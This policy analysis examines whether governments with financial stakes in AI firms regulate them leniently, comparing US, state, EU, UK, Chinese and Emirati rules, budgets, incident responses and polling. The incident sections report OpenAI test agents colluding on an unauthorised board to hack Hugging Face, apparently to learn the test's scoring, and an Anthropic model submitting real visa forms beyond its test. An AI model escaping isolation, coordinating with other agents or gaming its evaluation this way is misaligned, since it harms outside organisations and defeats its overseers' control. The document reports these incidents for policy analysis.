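On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess both, and appoint a board committee to make sure problems get fixed.

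The president used no legal power, and the accord created none, though it mentions that its steps might become law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or agreed testing method, so each can choose who judges it and how. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

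The signatories also promised to meet regularly and agree on standards. This creates a legal risk, because competitors who jointly decide to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged plan to "pace" development. A binding rule would have avoided much of this risk, since companies that obey the same law don't need to agree with one another to slow down.

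The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban sets no standard for how safe a model must be, but a company that advertised safeguards it didn't have could violate it. The FTC can demand documents and order a company to change its practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. The investigation is based on consumer protection, which is closer to safety than the basis for the export order was.

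An investigation may end without any action, and the FTC official who would have to penalise a developer also has a part in promoting the industry. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group that Trump set up in October to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI. In the December order, Trump had also asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter AI models' outputs.

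Federal prosecutors have so far been told to pursue people who misuse AI. The June order gave priority to cases against hackers who use it, and in November the Justice Department announced a task force against foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters. The Democratic majorities elected to Congress that month will probably investigate the AI companies themselves, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

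### California

California is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that governments are lenient toward AI industries they profit from. It hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the boom in AI share prices has supplied a noticeable part of its tax revenue. On that view, California should have weaker rules than states without an AI industry.

California's first attempt at a strict rule failed. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that did.

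OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were worried about the effect on the state's "innovation economy".

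Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and so might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. He had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous month. It is hard to tell whether he was protecting the industry or wanted a different kind of rule.

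Exactly a year later, he signed a different kind of rule, SB 53. It applies to developers of the largest models and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic harm. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who report such dangers. The law took effect in January 2026.

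SB 53 left out the most expensive parts of SB 1047. It doesn't require companies to hire auditors or build in a way to shut models down, and it doesn't let the state block a model's release because of the danger it poses. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's strictest requirements. After rejecting SB 1047, which might have noticeably reduced its tax revenue, California therefore passed a binding safety law that was unlikely to do so.

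That pattern fits a narrower thesis, that a host government accepts cheap rules and resists expensive ones. But it also fits a government that thinks expensive rules are a mistake, or one that gave in to lobbying. The timing doesn't favour an explanation based on revenue. California's income from the AI boom grew between 2024 and 2025, and its budget was short in both years, yet the governor agreed to a binding rule in 2025.

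In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its published plan called for, which would violate California's SB 53. OpenAI denied the accusation. By early October 2026, California was not publicly known to have fined any developer under the law. This may be because the state is lenient, companies are complying, or investigators need more than nine months to build a first case.

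Crowell & Moring reports that California enacted laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, who would check developers' claims. Two bills had addressed the subject. AB 1405 began as a proposal for auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct, to prevent developers from hiring friends as auditors. SB 813 was more controversial because its early version offered companies protection from lawsuits if they had their models certified as safe.

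The AI Now Institute described SB 813 as letting companies certify themselves. Under the bill's 2025 text, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have done the certifying, but developers could have chosen which one to use. An organisation that failed too many models might therefore have lost customers, much as state banking departments may worry about losing banks that switch charters. A register of auditors doesn't solve this problem unless somebody also checks their work, and validating auditors does little for safety if developers don't have to use them.

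### New York and Illinois

No frontier AI developer has its headquarters in New York or Illinois, so both states have less to lose from regulation than California does. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

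Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on dangerous releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act still requires faster reports than California's law, within 72 hours of an incident, and creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

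Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits to the transparency plans and incident reports that other states require. Audits cost more than reports, and an auditor can find faults that a company may not want to disclose.

The three states only partly fit the leniency thesis. Illinois has the smallest AI industry of the three and is the only one that requires audits. But New York's governor removed the toughest parts of the state's act, even though New York earns relatively little from frontier developers. She may have wanted companies to face the same duties on both coasts. The industry had also lobbied hard for changes, and Trump issued his order against state laws shortly before she signed. Three states are too few to separate these explanations.

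### The European Union

The European Union hosts few frontier developers but has the strongest binding powers over them. Under its AI Act, companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

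By early October 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only about two months and had announced no fine. Its first cases will help show whether financial interest affects enforcement, because most of the companies it can punish pay most of their taxes elsewhere. If the Commission is much stricter than the United States with the same models, the EU's smaller financial interest could be one reason. But the EU also has a longer tradition of regulating technology, and the Commission may hesitate to impose a large fine because the US government would probably treat it as an attack on American business.

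The EU has been more lenient about rules that burden its own companies. The AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or controlling medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponed duties fall on thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the duties for general-purpose models, which the EU left in force, fall mainly on American developers.

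Officials attributed the delay to late technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. In the same law, the EU also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material. Still, the AI Now Institute had already described a broad shift in Europe in 2025, when the Commission dropped a planned law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the planned rules for general-purpose models by proposing that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and the French state owned a small part of Mistral through its public investment bank, Bpifrance. The other governments and the European Parliament insisted on binding duties, although the final text reserved the strictest ones for the largest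 models.

This is the clearest case of governments seeking weaker AI rules for their own developers. The public stake doesn't seem to have been decisive, because Germany took the same position though it wasn't a known shareholder in Aleph Alpha, and Italy joined them though it had no developer of similar standing. All three hoped for a European industry that could compete with America's. As with the Irish fines, governments with a less direct interest helped overrule those close to the companies.

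### Britain, China and the United Arab Emirates

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government announced that it would place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by September 2026 it had introduced no bill. A government update on AI policy that month again listed none. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

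The British government has an economic stake in AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and ministers have courted American companies to build data centres in Britain. However, The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration. UK AISI tests models before release, but only with the developers' consent. It has found serious faults in several of them but has no power to keep them off the market.

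China's government owns more of its AI industry than Western governments own of theirs, and regulates it more tightly. The state launched a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in 2025, and local governments subsidise computing power. State bodies also hold small "golden shares" in units of large technology companies, which give them influence over decisions but little profit. Developers must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content.

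Chinese regulators enforce these rules. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the internet regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that let users swap faces without consent. Much of the enforcement protects the Communist Party's control of information, so it isn't a good measure of how China would treat a profitable model that could help someone build a weapon. But it shows that a state can invest heavily in an industry and still police it strictly when its leaders care about what the rules protect.

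The United Arab Emirates comes closest to the pattern the leniency thesis predicts. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The country is building one of the world's largest data-centre complexes with American partners, and its state-funded institutes develop their own models. The UAE has a data protection law and voluntary AI principles, but no binding safety rule for frontier developers.

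Even here, other explanations are just as good. The Emirates have used light regulation to attract many industries, including some in which the state holds no shares. The country is also small and depends on American chips, so it would risk losing access to them if it turned away an American model.

### Comparing the governments

There is no common measure of what each government gains from AI firms, so the second column of the table is a rough judgement. The last column includes actions under laws that are not safety rules.

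| Government | Gain from AI firms | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Enforcement acts publicly known by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Large in cash and military value, small as a share of revenue | None | Two Anthropic models withdrawn under export law; FTC investigation |
| California | Large, including a noticeable share of tax revenue | Safety plans and incident reports (SB 53) | No known fine |
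| New York | Moderate | Safety plans and incident reports (RAISE Act) | None; act in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Small | Plans, reports and audits (SB 315) | None known |
| European Union | Moderate, with few frontier developers | Risk assessment, reports and possible withdrawal (AI Act) | No known fine; powers began in August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Moderate | None | None; voluntary tests only |
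| China | Large, with state investment | Security assessments, labels and content rules | Thousands of products removed or restricted |
| United Arab Emirates | Large for its size, with state investment | None | None known |

The table shows no simple relationship between how much a government gains from AI and whether it has binding safety rules. Among the governments that gain the most, China and California have binding rules, while the US federal government and the Emirates have none. Britain gains less than these four and also has none. The government that hosts most of the industry is the only one known to have forced a frontier developer to withdraw a leading model.

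The comparison can't isolate the effect of profit, partly because the governments differ in almost everything else. The US administration opposes regulation on principle and fears falling behind China. China's government wants to control speech. The EU regulates many industries strictly and has few frontier developers to protect. The comparison covers eight governments and at least four possible motives, so nearly any explanation can be made to fit.

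The eight governments also influence one another, so they aren't eight independent tests. The US president threatened states that regulate AI, New York copied California, and Britain waited for Washington. Developers also respond to rules. If a government attracts AI investment because it has few rules, the table would show large gains alongside weak rules even though the weak rules came first.

The rules also differ in how much they demand. A duty to publish a safety plan and a power to withdraw a model both count as binding, but only withdrawal threatens a developer's sales. Profit should influence governments most when a rule is expensive, so the informative cases are those in which a government had to decide whether to stop a valuable product. There have been very few so far, and governments justified most of them on national security grounds, where even a lenient government may act firmly.

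A better test would follow one government as its financial interest changed. If the United States bought shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, for example, researchers could compare how long officials held back each company's models before and after the purchase. They would need the dates and results of the government's reviews, which the administration has kept confidential.

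## Public money for AI oversight and incident response

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has $10 million a year for all its work, including the reviews that the US administration keeps confidential. By November 2026, the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its test results.

Budgets are a fair measure of how much a government wants its safety policy to work, but a weaker measure of its leniency toward the AI industry. An agency may have little money because it is new or because the government is cutting spending in general. Much of the response to AI incidents in 2026 also cost the public little, because the developers did the work.

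### CAISI's budget and directors

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. When Congress settled the 2026 budget in January, it told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could spend much less on the center and still follow the instruction.

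The center lost two directors in 2026. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the government hired one in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. The center still publishes general advice, including a guide to AI incidents that it wrote with two other agencies in October. But without the reports on particular systems, outsiders can't tell whether the testers found a fault and their superiors ignored it.

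Testing is probably getting harder too. Developers now sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way. The tester has to examine every step the agent took, which takes longer than checking a final answer.

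Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

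The testers already worked in the department that holds the government's Intel shares, so the move doesn't obviously bring them closer to a financial interest. The informality of the arrangement seems more worrying. Without a law specifying who appoints the director and who receives the results, it is hard to establish afterwards who saw a finding and who decided not to act on it.

OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests it didn't want a weak tester. But CAISI can't block a model, so a larger budget would put little burden on OpenAI. A respected federal tester would also help developers argue that states needn't regulate them separately.

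### What Congress has proposed for 2027

On 25 June 2026 the House Science, Space and Technology Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money through a separate spending law.

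The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, and withdrew that too. The committee's Republican chairman said he supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later.

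Obernolte comes from the state that hosts most frontier developers, so his request counts against the idea that politicians close to the industry always want weak oversight. He is also leading a broader draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would give CAISI a legal basis, add safety provisions for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. Developers might therefore face a stronger federal tester and fewer state rules.

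The spending proposals are smaller. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended "up to" $15 million for CAISI in 2027. Some of that would have to fund a new grant programme on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location, so little of the extra $5 million might reach the testers. The committee also recommended cutting NIST's total budget by $547 million, or about 30 per cent. Most of that cut would fall outside NIST's main research budget, which would lose $119 million, or 14 per cent, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*.

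The same bill would nearly double the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, to $450 million, or 30 times CAISI's maximum. The bureau polices exports of many goods besides AI, but the House committee was evidently willing to fund enforcement aimed at keeping technology from foreign rivals. Funding on that scale is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to police the industry.

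The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for everything the bill covers, about $1 billion more than the House version. It supports AI research at NIST and other science agencies. The recommendations provide no money until both chambers pass the same bill and the president signs it.

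### Britain and the European Union

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that the British institute receives roughly $80 million a year. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so it spends around forty times as much per person on its institute.

Britain earns less from frontier developers than the United States does, so the gap fits the leniency thesis. But Britain also made AI safety a diplomatic priority in 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on the subject. Expert testers may give British ministers some influence over American companies they haven't chosen to regulate. And the comparison leaves out American testing in other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose detailed budget is secret, now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official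 term for AI.)

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable general-purpose models, began in 2024 with about €46.5 million from existing programmes. By 2025 it had more than 125 staff, according to the Commission. Some staff promote the development and use of AI in Europe, so neither figure covers only safety work. The office therefore has something close to a dual mandate, though most of the frontier developers it can penalise are American.

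### A shareholding beside a yearly budget

Reuters put OpenAI's March 2026 valuation at $852 billion. At that valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, more than 4,000 times CAISI's yearly budget. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a government could sell the stake only once but must fund the budget every year.

A fairer comparison is between CAISI's annual budget and what the holding could earn in a year. If the government sold such a stake and invested the proceeds at 4 per cent, it would receive about $1.7 billion a year, or 170 times CAISI's budget. To fund CAISI permanently at the same rate of return, it would need to invest $250 million, about 0.03 per cent of OpenAI at the March valuation. To fund the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed, it would need only about 0.3 per cent.

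Nobody could sell $42.6 billion of OpenAI's shares without affecting the price, but the federal government doesn't need to sell shares to raise CAISI's budget to $100 million. That increase would hardly reduce what the government collects from AI companies, so the budget is small by choice. Fiscal dependence could explain the low budget only indirectly, if officials feared that well-funded testers would find faults that led to costly restrictions.

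### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and only then moved to contain them.

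OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

Private organisations did most of the publicly known investigation. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, which studies ways to control AI systems, published their reports on 26 August. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, Axios reported. A senator can hold hearings and ask for documents, but no federal agency has a standing duty to investigate AI incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board has that duty for plane crashes.

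The costs seem to have fallen on the companies as well. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Hugging Face had to repair its systems. There was no public response fund. The companies could cover the costs themselves because OpenAI is rich and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. A small clinic attacked in the same way might not discover it for months, and might have no one to recover its costs from.

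### The visa applications

Anthropic's tests led to a smaller incident that affected the US government itself. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026.

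Anthropic reported the applications to the government, along with other unintended actions by its models, and disclosed them publicly in October. The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. But the first application had arrived about five months before the public disclosure. A model with a worse purpose, or a developer with less reason to be candid, could have caused much more trouble in that time.

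The incident prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately. The force's head, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence (MeriTalk, 2026).

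Clayton was in effect asking the developer to pay for incident response by doing the work. This is cheap for taxpayers and puts the cost on the company that caused the problem. But an instruction is less reliable than a legal duty if the company is bankrupt or disputes that it was responsible. The government may also have to let the developer's engineers into its systems, which some departments will not want.

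Some costs still fall on the public. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Police departments pay detectives for the hours they spend following up such a tip, and no police budget has a line for recovering that money from a developer.

### Australia's position

An AI system has also gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian investigators can examine the portal, but the records that would explain why an AI system accessed it are normally on the developer's computers, which are likely to be in another country because Australia hosts no frontier developer. Australian privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal data to notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. A foreign developer whose system gained access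 may have no matching duty to explain the system's actions.

The United States has more ways than Australia to make a developer cooperate. Clayton could tell Anthropic to help repair the damage knowing that the government had shut off two of the company's models four months earlier. Australia can sue or restrict a product at home, but it has no control over the export of American models and is a much smaller customer. Its taxpayers pay any cost of repairing a public portal that the government can't recover.

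If financial interest alone decided policy, Australia would want stricter rules than the United States, but its record before 2026 only partly fits that prediction. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails it had earlier considered. It also promised A$29.9 million (about US$20 million) to set up an AI safety institute. Australia wanted to attract data centres, so it still had investment to lose, but frontier developers' profits can hardly explain why it held back from binding rules.

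### What developers have to report

Existing reporting laws do not clearly cover these incidents. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Twenty incomplete visa forms probably meet neither test, and lawyers could argue about whether the attack on Hugging Face meets either.

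The federal guide published on 16 October 2026 is much broader. CAISI wrote it with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's main cyber-defence agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the guide's central idea, a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and breaks through limits its operator set. An AI system might be the target of an ordinary cyberattack, but it causes a control incident itself, for example by breaking into another company's computers or making a payment without permission.

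The guide also defines a near miss, an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Reports of near misses would ease the shortage of data on AI enforcement. But the definition of a control incident excludes cases in which someone tricks an agent with hidden instructions, because the agent is then, in a sense, doing what it was told, even though a hospital whose records leaked this way would suffer the same harm.

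The guide recommends ten practices for developers that train or test agents. For example, developers should give each agent only the access it needs and be able to stop it quickly. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes, as OpenAI's agents did. All ten practices are voluntary, and the developers would pay for them.

The leniency thesis doesn't predict much resistance to a duty as light as reporting incidents. Reports can still hurt a company if they scare off customers or investors. Anthropic filed papers for a public sale of shares in October, the month it disclosed the visa applications. A company in that position has an incentive to keep incidents quiet, but also a legal reason to tell investors about serious risks before they buy.

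### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the task force on 4 October 2026. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton would lead it with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. All four have other government jobs.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days to report to the president, according to Hindustan Times. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Under the charter, the force must also examine whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

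The force is therefore supposed to warn about too much regulation while deciding whether to recommend more. Considering both is sensible, but Trump also gave the force the job of keeping the United States dominant in AI, so it combines promotion and oversight much as the old nuclear and offshore oil agencies did. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

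Its leaders told AI companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the October meeting. Clayton told a television interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", MeriTalk reported, but he also said that it should avoid holding developers back.

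Michael is to design the system through which companies will report incidents. He works for the Pentagon, so a developer in a dispute with the military, as Anthropic has been, might hesitate to tell him about its mistakes. The Cyber Safety Review Board had a similar problem with victims of the telecommunications hack. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

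Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. The council will look at cybersecurity, biosecurity and whether developers can control their models and be held accountable for them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December members of the task force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord and agreed on dates for some of its promises. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, which again moves the cost of oversight from the public to the developers.

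The force was not known to have made its recommendations by early December 2026. Its 120 days, counted from the adoption of the charter, end on 12 February 2027. The president created the force and can dissolve it just as easily. Representative Trahan has criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

Congress could pass a law requiring incident reports. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support mandatory reporting to Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he puts the Democrats' new strength at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the bill would need about 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

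## What voters and AI companies press governments to do

Republicans in Congress would decide whether to vote for a reporting law partly based on what their voters want, and most Republicans tell pollsters that the government has done too little to regulate AI. AI companies and their investors also press governments, some for stricter rules and some for looser ones. Pressure from voters or from the industry could outweigh a government's financial interest in AI or add to it.

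### What Americans tell pollsters

The most direct question about regulation appears in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight per cent chose "too little" and 8 per cent "too much". Democrats were the most likely to choose "too little", at 80 per cent, but 58 per cent of Republicans did too. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

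These answers don't show which rules people want. Asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life, people were most pessimistic about privacy, followed by children's safety online and jobs. A government could respond to all three worries without testing frontier models.

In a poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, the president's usual argument against regulation.

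Quinnipiac University published two polls of voters at the end of September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The polling analyst Tim Malloy, quoted in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), described this as a choice between a candidate who wants guardrails and would "slow it down a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go". If the poll question was worded similarly, voters who wanted safety rules without a slowdown had no good answer. People who support standards in a poll might also feel differently about a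 rule that raised their taxes or delayed a product they used.

Voters are about as firm about data centres. In the September poll, 73 per cent opposed having one built in their community, as did 55 per cent of Republicans, The National reported. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) put Gallup's figure at seven in ten in May. The Annenberg survey found 61 per cent opposed in the summer, up from 49 per cent in the spring. Rasmussen Reports published *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* nearly three weeks after the November election. The Annenberg survey let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and a quarter did, which may explain part of the difference between the polls.

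For *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It found that 57 per cent opposed a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent opposed one that came with safety guardrails. The wording probably contributed to the drop, since it offered people safeguards without a price.

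Pollsters have published much less on whether voters want the government to own shares in AI companies. Voters might tolerate weak rules more readily if they received some of the profits from a public stake. Some companies are now offering to share their gains. In autumn 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund if shareholders approved, and Elon Musk promised every child in America one share in SpaceX, which also develops AI models. A SpaceX share was then worth about $147, according to The National. A gift of that size is unlikely to change how a parent votes, though a regular income from AI shares might.

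Many people who want regulation doubt they will get it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar doubts across age groups. About four in ten adults in the Associated Press poll trusted neither party on AI. Politicians who fail to enforce a rule may lose little support if voters never expected them to enforce it.

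### Whether AI changed votes in November 2026

The clearest results came from local ballots on data centres. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted in these places.

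These votes are good evidence that public opinion can outweigh a government's financial interest. Data centres pay local taxes, and in earlier polling more people thought they would be good for local tax revenue than bad, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters rejected them anyway. But residents also feared higher electricity bills and heavy water use, which they would notice at home, whereas few people would notice a dangerous fault in an AI model before it hurt someone. Politicians may also find it easier to refuse a data centre's building permit than to regulate the models that run inside it.

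The effect on the congressional elections is harder to establish. Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm, said at the panel discussion Mills covered that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Yet Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Both findings can be right, because voters can rate several issues as important but have to choose one when a pollster asks for their main reason. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy worried voters more.

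Opposition to data centres didn't reliably make voters switch parties. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The Democrats Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned on the issue and beat Republican incumbents, but Democrats gained across the country in the same election. AI may have decided a few close races, but it probably didn't decide who controls Congress.

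Governor Greg Abbott, whom Hinojosa beat, had predicted that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found Texas was still issuing some, and that officials then shut down the automatic permit system. Public pressure changed the governor's policy, but the state carried it out only after an outside group checked the records.

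### What changed in Congress

Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and will run its committees from January 2027. The main immediate change is their power to investigate. Senator Ed Markey predicted that technology executives would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). A committee could demand the test results that CAISI has stopped publishing, or ask officials why they allowed a model's release. The president can't veto an investigation, although his administration could resist a subpoena in court.

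The incoming members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. Passing a federal law will be harder for them because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A party with 56 seats must win over at least four Republicans before the president decides whether to sign. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that opponents can block or dilute a bill much more easily than supporters can pass it. Some Democrats also sound cautious. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 of support from an industry-backed group, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

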